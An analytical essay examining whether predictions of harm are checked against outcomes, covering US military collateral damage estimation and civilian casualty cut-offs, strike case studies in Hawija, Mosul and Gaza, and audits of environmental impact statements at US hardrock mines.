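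When a target may soon escape, a forward observer or an aircraft crew can make a "field" estimate, which is usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method that carries more risk. They also describe all estimates as perishable. In 2009 they required images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing seemed to have changed. In 2015 they allowed older images as long as the analyst told the commander about the added risk.

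The 2009 text states that the method "does not predict the actual outcome of weapon employment", while the 2015 text calls the result an estimation of the outcome. Either way, commanders use the figure as a prediction when they compare it with a limit on casualties.

### The casualty cut-off

Until 2018, that limit was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number in each operation's rules of engagement. An estimate at or below it counted as "low", and the strike could go ahead under the conditions the analyst had assumed. An estimate above it counted as "high", and the decision passed up to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it. The Joint Chiefs insisted that the method should not be the only reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target.

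The number of expected civilian casualties at which a strike needed higher approval varied widely. *Guest Post* (2011), by the law professor Gregory McNeal, gives two examples. In Iraq around 2005, a planned strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or above if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, the threshold was one. Commanders in the field could therefore have approved a strike with 10 expected civilian casualties in Iraq, but not in Afghanistan.

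Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against the Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the cut-off originated in a strike called off on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A military lawyer stopped the strike, which was aimed at the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, because nobody could prove that the four people nearby were not civilians. Gersten said US Central Command then held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that commanders could overrule such objections and approve strikes when the estimate was below the limit.

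Gersten also described asking for permission to exceed the cut-off. He said Lloyd Austin, who then led Central Command, agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to use a commander's judgment. This is one officer's recollection, and it doesn't cover strikes that officers never proposed because the estimate was too high. But if superiors approved every request, an estimate above the cut-off affected who made the decision more than whether the strike happened.

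The Pentagon removed cut-off values from the method in 2018, and its spokesman Mike Howard said it had not found them "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general, argued that the cut-off of zero used for much of the campaign against the Islamic State was far stricter than international law, prolonged the war and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, countered that lower cut-offs are associated with less civilian harm because they give commanders a clear message. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued cut-offs because they required officials to discuss in advance how many deaths they would accept.

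Garlasco had a different objection to the cut-off, which was that a limit on predicted deaths is of little use if nobody knows how accurate the predictions are. The objection applies even without a cut-off, because commanders still have to weigh the expected deaths. In 2021, officials were still debating whether to bring the cut-off back or replace it with something non-numerical.

Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Legality depends on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, and the actual harm matters only as evidence of whether the attacker's judgment was reasonable. So an attack can be lawful even if the estimate behind it was badly wrong. But it seems harder to call an estimate reasonable if the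 same method has repeatedly been wrong in the same direction and nobody has checked.

### The dispute over calibration

The military has tested the part of the method that deals with weapons. The hazard distances are based partly on weapons tests, and a technical group that serves all the armed forces must validate the tools that calculate them. The Joint Chiefs also train analysts and examine them on applying the method correctly, but those exams don't test whether the method itself is right.

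In 2010, the Joint Staff's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* called for validating the military's casualty estimation tools with real-world data. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote it and later became a director at the research group CNA, repeated the call in a 2018 study. Defense Daily quotes the 2018 study as saying that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data to test its accuracy". The study proposed comparing estimates with actual outcomes and looking for situations in which the estimates go wrong. It noted that this could help commanders as well as civilians, because correcting overestimates would allow strikes that the military avoids unnecessarily.

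The Pentagon replied in 2021 that it already updates the method with analyses of weapons and strikes. Howard added that it was "generally not practical" to isolate how much one tool reduces civilian casualties, because too many other things affect the result, including what the enemy does and the other precautions US forces take. Lewis strongly disagreed, writing that such statistics were practical and that the differences already observed between predicted and actual damage made them necessary.

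Howard's objection is reasonable but doesn't answer Lewis, because the two were partly talking about different things. Howard's answer is about whether the tool saves lives, and judging that requires knowing what would have happened without it. The eagle studies show how hard that is, even with a comparison site and a single kind of harm. Checking calibration requires only a record of each estimate and a reliable count afterward.

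In a calibration study, investigators would have to sort strikes by what, if anything, went wrong, because two errors in the estimates could partly cancel in an average. The estimates may be too high for strikes that go as planned, because some of the method's assumptions are deliberately cautious. They may be too low overall, because the method leaves out malfunctions and mistaken targets. Investigators also could not check the estimates for strikes that commanders called off.

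Lewis attributed the lack of progress to the Pentagon having nobody responsible for this work and no resources dedicated to it. Scores of other recommendations on civilian casualties had also made little progress over ten years, and very little had followed even from a 2018 review that the Secretary of Defense had approved.

### McNeal's defence

McNeal wrote the best-known public defence of the method to correct the impression that drone pilots drop bombs as they please. He reports that civilian casualties occurred in fewer than 1 percent of Central Command's planned operations that followed the method. The cause was a failure to identify the target correctly in 70 percent of those cases and a weapon malfunction in 22 percent. A commander had knowingly accepted civilian casualties in only the remaining 8 percent.

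The origin of these figures is unclear. McNeal lists sources for the research as a whole, including interviews, training materials, press accounts, and documents released by the government or published by WikiLeaks, but links none of them to the percentages. McNeal's conclusion begins with the condition "Assuming my statistics and description are accurate". The figures also cover only operations that followed the method, and McNeal acknowledges in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that forces can't always follow it in combat.

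A low rate has some independent support. Garlasco, then at Human Rights Watch, had done research on the ground in Afghanistan. He said in PBS's *U.S. Considers Ways to Prevent Civilian Deaths While Battling Afghan Insurgency* that civilian casualties had practically ceased to be a problem in planned air strikes there. The problem was with strikes in support of troops already under fire.

A low rate doesn't show that the casualty estimates are accurate. Taking McNeal's figures at face value, at most 100 of 10,000 planned operations would cause civilian casualties. About 70 of these would involve the wrong target and 22 a faulty weapon, and the method assumes that neither happens. Commanders would have expected casualties in only about 8, and McNeal doesn't say how their estimates compared with the real numbers.

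The three causes also add up to 100 percent, so they don't include strikes in which the target was right and the weapon worked, but more civilians were present than the analyst had estimated. Either no such strikes occurred or the people who sorted the cases had no category for them. Lewis told Defense Daily of "a systematic problem" in which strikes on buildings caused casualties that nobody approving the strikes had anticipated. Some of these strikes may have involved mistaken identification, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

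One of McNeal's own examples suggests that outcome data can be useful. A special operations task force in Afghanistan noticed that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft supporting troops struck walled compounds. It could learn this from a record of which strikes had gone wrong, without a perfect measure of any tool's effectiveness. The task force's commander restricted such strikes, and incidents fell dramatically. The international force later adopted the restriction throughout the country.

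### Why the outcome data are weak

All these figures depend on someone noticing the civilian deaths. In one internal US military review of 21 cases in which ground inquiries had found civilian casualties, the casualties had not been detected in air video in 19. If a tally relied on video alone and missed incidents at that rate, the true number of incidents would be about ten times the number recorded. That multiplier is too crude to apply to McNeal's 1 percent, because 21 cases are few and investigators probably went where someone had already reported a problem. Still, the review shows that the absence of visible casualties in air video is weak evidence that there were none.

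Video can also distort calibration because analysts may use it both before a strike, to judge how many people are in a building, and afterward, to look for casualties. A family that stays indoors may not be visible either time. Predicted and observed casualties are then both zero, so a calibration study based on this video would count the prediction as accurate even if the strike killed the family.

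Ground inquiries would break this link between the two errors. According to Garlasco in Defense Daily, the international force in Afghanistan carried them out until 2015, and the US military no longer talked to victims and witnesses as it once had. Garlasco had investigated air strikes in hostile areas for the United Nations and thought the Pentagon could do the same. Investigators may not be able to visit every site, but calibration doesn't require that. Inquiries at a random sample of strikes, including those with no complaints, would give a better estimate of the error than video of all of them.

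### From 2024 to 2026

The military's formal duty to learn from civilian harm has grown. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 requires commands to assess reported harm in a standard way, and a 2024 instruction from the Joint Chiefs, CJCSI 5840.01, requires periodic reviews. But CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) describes the US approach to reducing civilian harm as inconsistently applied. Since 2025, the Pentagon has also cut the staff who work on civilian harm, which makes the lack of resources that Lewis complained of harder to fix. There is no public sign that anyone has done the calibration.

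The latest official figures are in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, sent to Congress in August 2026. It attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to US operations in 2025, all from three air strikes in Yemen. Because the area was contested, the units involved relied on intelligence, images and open sources instead of visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses. Central Command was still assessing 15 other reported incidents in Yemen.

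These totals are uncertain because the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the third strike, while its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. If the text is right, the totals should be 132 killed and 264 injured. The same document adds casualties from two operations in 2018, one in Iraq and one in Somalia. In the Iraqi case, assessors used site visits and witness interviews and counted 8 dead and 14 injured. An outcome audit that ended after one year, or even five, would have missed these casualties.

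The department's procedures could support a calibration study. Assessors already use planning data from before the strike, which probably includes the estimate. The official purposes of an assessment include identifying what caused the harm and learning from it. But the report does not give an expected number of casualties for any incident, so Congress cannot tell whether the commanders who approved the strike on the port of Ras Isa expected 80 civilian deaths or none.

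## Strikes in Hawija, Mosul and Gaza: what the estimates left out

Investigators and journalists have uncovered enough of the planning behind a few strikes to compare the expected harm with the actual harm. They looked into these strikes because civilians had died, so the cases can show how estimates go wrong but not how often.

### Hawija: one shed at risk

In late May 2015, the US-led coalition against the Islamic State was preparing to bomb a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the group made car bombs. *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), CENTCOM's summary of the US investigation, describes an approval process that took four days. (CIVCAS means civilian casualties, and a VBIED is a car bomb.) A working group considered the target on 28 May, and a coordination board validated it the next day. The coalition's commander then put it on a list for rapid attack, and the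 deputy commander for air approved the strike on 31 May.

Analysts expected the bombs to affect only one structure outside the target, a shed, according to military documents that The New York Times obtained and The Intercept examined. The chief of targets at US Central Command, whose name is blacked out, wrote in an email that the staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable". Zero civilian casualties was one of the coalition's targeting criteria, which are covered in the report of the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a Dutch commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager.

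Two Dutch F-16s struck just after midnight on 3 June. Their bombs set off the explosives in the factory, and the blast reached far beyond the site. CENTCOM counted 136 buildings destroyed and 544 damaged. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. Researchers from the peace organization PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi group Al-Ghad counted at least 85 dead and reported damage to 6,000 homes and 1,200 businesses.

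The estimate was wrong because the method leaves out secondary explosions. Reworking the plan could not fix that, because a smaller bomb or a different fuze may still set off whatever is stored in the building. In a 2020 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one member said it looked as if analysts had kept calculating until the result was zero. That is a little unfair, since the changes may have made the bombs themselves less dangerous to the neighbours, but the zero did not include the danger from secondary explosions.

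The chief of targets still called the estimate "perfectly accurate", arguing that the method does not account for secondary explosions. This is defensible if "accurate" means that the analysts followed the method. But a commander uses the estimate to predict what a strike will damage, and this estimate predicted damage to one shed.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the explosion

The chief of targets also argued that nobody could have foreseen the size of the blast, and that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". Sarah Holewinski Yager, a Human Rights Watch official, replied in The Intercept that planners may be unable to determine the effects of a secondary explosion, but that they can know explosives are present and even roughly how large an explosion might be.

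Blast physics favours Yager. The distance $r$ at which a blast wave weakens to a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive, $W$:

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} = \left(\frac{W_2}{W_1}\right)^{1/3}$$

Airwars reported on a Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015 that put the factory's contents at "probably more than 18,060 kilos" of explosives. A common 500-pound bomb, the GBU-38, holds about 87 kilograms. At the weight given in the email, the stockpile held about 207 times as much explosive as the bomb, and the same blast pressure would reach about six times as far. If only a tenth of the stockpile exploded, that pressure would still reach 2.7 times as far as it would from the bomb. A tenfold error in the weight therefore changes the estimated distance by a factor of only about two.

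The rule is crude, since it assumes that everything explodes at once and in the open, and homemade explosives may be weaker than military ones. But a rough radius, combined with the population densities the method already uses, would probably have given a casualty figure well above zero.

The email dates from the month of the strike and may have been sent after it, so planners may not have known the amount beforehand. But they knew explosives were there, because their own documents describe an active bomb factory and weapons cache. The method already requires a casualty figure for targets that could release a toxic cloud or a flood, and a similar rule could cover known stores of explosives.

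Such a rule might not have stopped the strike. James Terry, the general who approved the target, presumably knew that bomb factories contain explosives and could have asked for a figure. He may also have thought that leaving the factory alone would lead to more deaths, since it was making car bombs. But the analysts had listed only a shed as expected collateral damage to weigh against those deaths.

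### Why the Dutch could not check the estimate

A Dutch officer called the red card holder could refuse a target on behalf of the Netherlands. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), the Sorgdrager Commission found that this officer had little information on which to base a decision. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance developed the targets and passed them to other countries to attack. The Dutch had no intelligence of their own on Hawija, no means of verifying what the Americans told them, and no military lawyer there to advise the red card holder. They had anticipated this problem in their doctrine from late 2014 but had not acted on it.

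Some of the missing information was less secret. According to PAX, the Commission concluded that the Netherlands could and should have known that people lived around the factory, many of them displaced from elsewhere. Their presence was a reason for the red card holder to ask how far the blast would reach, though it could not have answered that question.

Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister at the time, had told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. The Commission found this untrue, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), because the weapons were deployed remotely and the pilot had no say. The attack had passed several boards and a national veto, but extra approvals add little protection when everyone relies on the same estimate and nobody can check it.

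The Dutch record of the outcome was also wrong. Just Security reports that the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" to the after-action form's question about suspected civilian harm, for lack of "hard evidence". The military later said someone had recorded over the video taken after the strike because it showed nothing important. The video turned up at a military base in March 2025 and showed the industrial area "completely wiped out" and neighbouring homes badly damaged. A calibration study based on Dutch after-action forms would have counted Hawija as a success, although the American investigation had concluded by September 2015 that civilian deaths were probable.

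The Dutch defence minister accepted all of the Commission's recommendations in March 2025. The ministry has committed to including legal and intelligence expertise in the approval of every strike, and plans to agree with its partners in advance on how they will report civilian casualties. The edition of the American method that followed the 2015 one is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still excludes secondary explosions.

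### Al-Jadidah: planted explosives and unseen families

On 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers were firing on Iraqi troops from the second floor of a building in al-Jadidah, a district of Mosul. A US commander approved a strike with one GBU-38 bomb, fuzed to explode after a short delay. Isler, who investigated the strike, reports in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017) that the commander expected the effects to stay on the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building.

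Instead, the building collapsed, killing 101 civilians who were sheltering on the lower floors and four more people next door. Witnesses and news outlets reported that another 36 people might have been inside, but investigators could not establish what had happened to them.

Islamic State fighters had planted explosives at the back of the second floor. Isler estimates that they weighed more than four times as much as the explosive in the bomb. The evidence includes a crater well away from where the bomb went off and residues of chemicals that the bomb did not contain. Nobody on the coalition side knew about the explosives or the civilians, whom a neighbour had invited in after fighters drove them from their homes.

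So many civilians died only because both mistakes were made. Without the planted explosives, most of the people downstairs would probably have survived, and if the families had not been there, the four people next door might have been the only civilians killed. Correcting only the mistake about the families would have prevented the strike. Isler wrote in documents quoted by Defense Daily that the commander would not have approved it had he known how many civilians were inside.

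No one made even an informal collateral damage estimate for the building just before the strike. The commander, John Richardson, said in the same documents that this was because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi soldiers within 65 metres of the building, and because an analysis of civilian movements had indicated that civilians were unlikely to be there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

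John Emery, a scholar who has written about the military's use of such estimates, called this negligence. He said the military's own earlier assessment had shown a high probability of civilian casualties. Defense Daily found that the information given to Central Command before the strike was contradictory on this point. A quick estimate might not have helped. If the analyst had believed the building was empty and had followed a method that excludes secondary explosions, the result would have been the same.

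Isler concludes that the commander "could not have predicted" the civilians' presence. That seems fair for this building, because Iraqi soldiers had been watching it and saw no civilians enter. It is less convincing for the district as a whole. Surveillance had shown fighters forcing families out of their homes and planting explosives. Planners assumed the district was held by fighters, but the evicted families needed somewhere to go, and some had gone to a neighbour's house. The strike was the sixth of 81 that the coalition carried out that day in support of the same advance, so a general assumption that buildings were empty could have affected many decisions.

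### Mosul University: seven weeks out of date

On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the campus of Mosul University while another coalition member attacked the building next to it. The coalition had identified both as Islamic State headquarters. The Dutch defence staff's investigation, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (Defensiestaf, 2026), found that nothing known at the time suggested civilians would be harmed. But two families were inside, packing to move out. The strike killed two men, four women and a child, and the defence ministry acknowledged their deaths in March 2026.

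The main error was relying on outdated information. Central Command had made its collateral damage estimate seven weeks before the strike, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, and the intelligence behind it was at least as old. The coalition's rules allowed a longer gap, though the exact limit is classified. Images seven weeks old would also have met the 90-day limit in the Joint Chiefs' 2009 instruction. The approval check therefore worked as designed, and Defensiestaf found no breach of procedure.

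The estimate's age may not fully explain why it was wrong. The Dutch investigators think the building was probably housing where Islamic State members had briefly lived with their families. If so, calling it a headquarters may have been wrong from the start, and a newer estimate that kept the label could also have missed the families. Planners had also treated the two buildings as one target, although a wall apparently separated them.

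The outcome took ten years to reach the official Dutch record. Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to Central Command in 2017. Central Command rated the report "non-credible" for lack of information and did not tell the Netherlands about it.

The Dutch ministry opened its investigation in 2023, after the news outlets NRC, NOS and Nieuwsuur reported that the strike had killed seven civilians from two families. Its investigators then visited the site and interviewed witnesses.

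Central Command still rates the allegation "non-credible", so its own records do not show that the estimate was wrong. Even the Dutch count leaves out two people who were burned while trying to rescue relatives, partly because the ministry did not regard their injuries as a direct result of the weapons.

Outdated data also seem to explain the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 165 civilians, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Pentagon investigators blamed old images, flawed intelligence and overreliance on the Maven targeting software, according to American media reports relayed in CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), and an analyst had noted the site's change of use in 2019 in a system not linked to the main database. The Pentagon planned to withhold the investigators'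 report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

### Gaza: estimating occupancy from phones

In Gaza, the Israeli military needed estimates for thousands of buildings within weeks. The fullest account of how it made them is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Seventeen of them described a simple statistical model that officers routinely used when they lacked better information.

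The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to work out what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the surrounding sector. In simplified form, if $n_0$ people lived in a building before the war, and phone use in the sector has gone from $P_0$ to $P_1$, the estimate is

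$$\hat n = n_0 \times \frac{P_1}{P_0}$$

If phone use has halved, a building that used to house ten people gets an estimate of five.

An order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack on Israel, set the limit for this estimate by letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached 10. A higher limit also makes a crude model easier to accept. An officer needs evidence that a building is empty to satisfy a limit of zero, but a rough guess may be enough to satisfy a limit of 20.

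A death in Gaza is therefore not always evidence of a bad prediction. If officers expected a strike to kill 18 civilians and it did, the prediction was right and the rule allowed the harm. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Kingsley also reports that senior commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger more than 100 civilians.

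### How the occupancy estimate could fail

On 16 November 2023, a strike hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. According to two brothers who survived, 52 were inside that day because dozens of relatives had moved in, and at least 42 of them died. The surrounding neighbourhood was largely empty, so the model would have estimated that only a few people remained in the house. If officers made an estimate for this strike, it is not public.

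Even if everyone in the neighbourhood had stayed, the formula would have given 16, less than a third of the real number. As long as phone use in a sector is below its pre-war level, the estimate for a building cannot exceed the number of people who lived there before the war. The estimate for a house with 16 pre-war residents would therefore always be under a limit of 20, however many relatives had moved in.

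Three officers told the Times that the model ignored people's tendency to gather in large groups during a war. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with ten residents each, and 300 of the 1,000 people remain. The model estimates three people per house. If all 300 have gathered in ten houses, those houses hold 30 people each and the other 90 are empty. The model's total and average are correct, but every crowded house would wrongly pass a limit of 20 people.

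Target selection can make this worse. An air force hunting militants tries to strike houses where someone is home, which in this example are only the crowded ones. It would expect three people in each house when there were 30. Checking the model against each sector's total population would not reveal the problem, so the model should be tested against counts of the people in the buildings struck.

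The phone data had other weaknesses. Power cuts and network failures made occupied areas look empty, and a phone near a boundary could appear to be in the wrong sector. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* adds that nobody outside the military knows how the model accounted for children, older people and others who may not carry phones. Because the model compares phone use with its earlier level, people without phones would not skew the estimate if their share of the population stayed constant. But if people with phones were more likely to leave, the model would underestimate how many people remained.

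The pre-war figures may also have been out of date. Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently posted online by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census.

Officers sometimes used better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or tracing the phones of a building's other pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for this, especially when the target was a low-ranking militant. Tracing might not have helped the Malakas, because most of the people in the house had not lived there before the war, and phone service across Gaza had failed several hours before the strike.

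Even a good estimate could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer with links to the militant group Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

### The Israeli military's answer

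The military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October, but said its methods "adhere to the rules of law". It called the war unprecedented and pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. It did not answer the questions about the occupancy model.

Just Security suggests that the military could defend the model by arguing that it had no feasible way to get better information early in the war, and that a statistical estimate was better than none. Statistical estimates can be more accurate than intelligence reports. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month, while intelligence reports put the figure at 1,400. German records later showed that it was 245.

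According to the article, the argument may hold for some strikes but is not a general excuse, because Israel had drones over all of Gaza and could observe any building within minutes. Drones can't see through roofs, so they would not have given an exact count, but they might have shown people going in and out of a house in a neighbourhood that was supposed to be nearly empty. According to internal assessments that the Times describes, Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues in November and December 2023 to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. Senior American special operations officers also warned repeatedly that the model's estimates were badly wrong.

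The tank estimate earned its reputation because someone later compared it with the factory records. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, which made it almost impossible to judge the model's accuracy. The military said a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. If officers kept their occupancy estimates, the panel could compare them with the number of people in each building.

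## Environmental impact statements checked against what happened

An environmental impact statement should be easier to check than a strike estimate because it is usually public, and the project stays in place for years, so investigators can visit it and take samples. Yet Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006) report in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* that they found no earlier document comparing the water predictions in US mining statements with the water quality that followed.

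### From prediction to permit

As Kuipers and colleagues describe it, the US procedure starts when a project such as a mine on public land needs a federal agency's approval. If the project may significantly affect the environment, the agency must prepare a statement that predicts the effects and compares the project with alternatives, including not building it. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind this procedure, requires a "hard look" at the effects, but limits on them come from other rules, such as water quality standards.

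The steps are similar in other countries. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, British Columbia and Queensland. Specialists list the potential impacts and propose mitigation (measures to prevent or reduce harm, such as a liner under a waste pond). They then judge whether the remaining impacts are "significant", and officials weigh those against the project's benefits. The predicted impacts that officials weigh therefore depend on a second prediction, of how well the mitigation will work.

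When Singh and colleagues collected their data, authorities had approved 78 percent of the projects, rejected only 4 percent, and were still considering the rest. Most predictions therefore have an outcome that somebody could measure.

Few people check how accurate impact predictions were, partly because nobody has to. Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025), in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*, found that no provincial agency is responsible for comparing a mine's social and economic results with the forecasts that helped get it approved. The work is also tedious. Kuipers and colleagues spent about 16 months obtaining impact documents because no single archive held them, and some states kept their water data only in disorganized paper records.

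### Scores for whole statements

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, tried to check 865 predictions from 28 UK projects with planning permission, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit 488, and judged 383 of these "accurate" or "nearly accurate" and 105 "inaccurate".

Wood and colleagues report a success rate of 79 percent among the predictions they could audit. Those successes make up 44 percent of all 865 predictions. The true rate would be 44 percent if every unauditable prediction was wrong and 88 percent if every one was right. It is presumably somewhere between, but the unauditable predictions may not be as accurate as the others, because a specialist who is unsure of an impact has a motive to describe it vaguely.

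The score also counts every prediction equally. A statement could be right about noise, dust and traffic but wrong about the one impact that should have stopped the project, and still score 75 percent.

Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. EIANZ likewise says that assessments rarely miss an impact entirely but commonly over- or under-predict. It seems easier to predict what kinds of impact will occur than how large they will be.

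In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley measured how close predictions came to the actual impacts, using only predictions that were quantified, critical and testable. He expressed accuracy as a ratio between the predicted and the actual impact, with 100 percent for a perfect match. Average accuracy was 44 percent, which is not comparable to the British 44 percent, a share of correct predictions. The average was 33 percent where the impact was worse than predicted and 53 percent where it was as predicted or milder. A score of 33 percent for an impact that was worse than predicted means that it was about three times as large as predicted. The errors that could cause a false permission were therefore larger on average.

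Molefe's master's dissertation, *Effective Impact Prediction*, reports a more favourable result for two power stations and a pumped-storage scheme built by the South African electricity company Eskom. Molefe judged 85 percent of the predicted impacts accurate, and the impact reports had included 91 percent of the impacts that occurred. But these figures mostly measure whether an impact occurred, not how large it was. Molefe also suggests that consultants may list many impacts to lower the risk of omitting one. Longer lists include more of the harms that occur, but they don't help an official decide whether any impact is over a limit.

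### Water quality at 25 American mines

The mine study by Kuipers and colleagues is more useful for judging a gate, because water quality standards set a definite threshold. Many metal ores contain sulfide minerals, which produce acid when mining exposes them to air and water. The acid dissolves metals and can carry them into streams and groundwater. To predict this contamination, specialists test rock samples for acid and contaminants (the geochemistry), work out where the water goes and how much it will be diluted (the hydrology), and allow for the planned mitigation.

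Kuipers and colleagues identified 183 major US metal mines that had operated since 1975, obtained impact documents for 71 of them, and chose 25 for detailed study. For each, they recorded two predictions, the "potential" water quality without mitigation and the "predicted" quality with it. They compared both with monitoring data.

Water at 21 of the 25 mines exceeded a standard. At two of them, the water may have been poor before mining began, which leaves 19 mines, or 76 percent, where mining was the cause.

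| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining caused water to exceed a standard | 15 | 13 |
| Of these, low impact predicted without mitigation | 4 | 2 |
| Of these, low impact predicted with mitigation | 11 | 10 |

The predictions that allowed for mitigation mattered most, but they were much worse than those that didn't at identifying which mines would pollute. Kuipers and colleagues identify only one mine, McLaughlin in California, whose surface water problems were correctly predicted with mitigation in place. Even there, acid drainage developed after specialists had predicted little of it.

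*Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites* (Maest, Kuipers and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper from the same project, points to a reason. Nearly all the statements predicted acceptable water quality after mitigation, and the agency could not have approved a mine without that prediction, with some exceptions for water in the pit itself. A company whose first plan fails can add mitigation on paper until the predicted water quality passes. This is the retry problem again, and it makes the prediction nearly the same whether or not a mine goes on to pollute.

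Earthworks, the campaign group that supported the study, summarizes it as showing that 100 percent of the mines predicted compliance. That is slightly too strong, because the McLaughlin mine was an exception and the study's wording is "nearly all".

### Whether a simpler rule would have done better

Kuipers and colleagues recommend using the potential impact, before mitigation, to decide whether a project needs a full statement. Statements for 14 of the 25 mines rated the potential for contaminants to leach from the rock as moderate or high. A rule that refused those 14 would have stopped 11 of the 19 mines where mining caused water to exceed standards, and 3 of the 6 where it did not. The other 8 polluting mines would have passed because their statements rated the potential as low or gave no information.

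Considering a mine's location as well as its potential for acid drainage or leaching improves the prediction. Thirteen mines had a moderate or high potential and were close to surface water or discharged into it. Surface water exceeded standards at 11 of them, although the impact statements for 10 of those 11 had predicted that it wouldn't. A rule that refused all 13 would have caught 11 of the 15 mines that polluted surface water and wrongly refused two others.

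The comparison is biased in the simple rule's favor, though. Kuipers and colleagues found the pattern in the same mines that would be used to test it here, so the rule would need testing on other mines. They also used the highest potential given in any of a mine's statements, including later ones written after problems had appeared. And under a rule that ignores mitigation, companies would get no credit for measures that work.

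### What failed at the mines

Kuipers and colleagues sorted the causes of the failed predictions into three groups. Mitigation failed at 16 mines, the geochemistry was inadequate at 11, and the hydrology was inadequate at 6. Some mines are in more than one group.

The geochemical failures often came from the choice of samples. A few samples may not represent the rock that is later mined, and mixing samples can hide rock that produces acid. In other cases, mining began before the long-term tests were finished, or planners assumed that digging would stay in oxidized rock. The hydrological errors included overestimating dilution at two mines and underestimating the size of storms at the Zortman and Landusky mine in Montana.

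Most of the mitigation failures were physical. At nine mines, a liner leaked, an embankment failed or tailings (the ground-up waste left after processing) spilled. At four, the plan to mix acid-producing rock with neutralizing rock or keep it separate failed. At three, the mitigation was inadequate or missing.

The lists of mines behind these totals show that the causes overlap. All six mines with poorly described hydrology also had poorly described geochemistry. Nine mines had both poorly described geochemistry and failed mitigation, and seven had failed mitigation alone. At those seven, a better description of the rock and water would not have corrected the prediction, because the error was expecting a liner or other measure to work. Validation would therefore have needed to cover the mitigation assumptions as well as the water model.

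There was often no water model to validate. Of the 24 mines that Maest and colleagues covered, nine have statements that list no predictive model, and another four have statements that list only a model of water quantity. A formal acceptance test, like the one for air pollution models, can be applied only if the specialists used a model.

The 76 percent figure should not be applied to all American mines. Kuipers and colleagues chose mines partly because water data were easy to get, and mines with known problems tend to have more data. They tried to balance this by including mines without notable impacts. Even so, 72 percent of the chosen mines had springs or groundwater within 50 feet of the surface, compared with 59 percent of the 71 mines they chose from. They also counted a brief, slight exceedance the same as a severe one that lasted for years.

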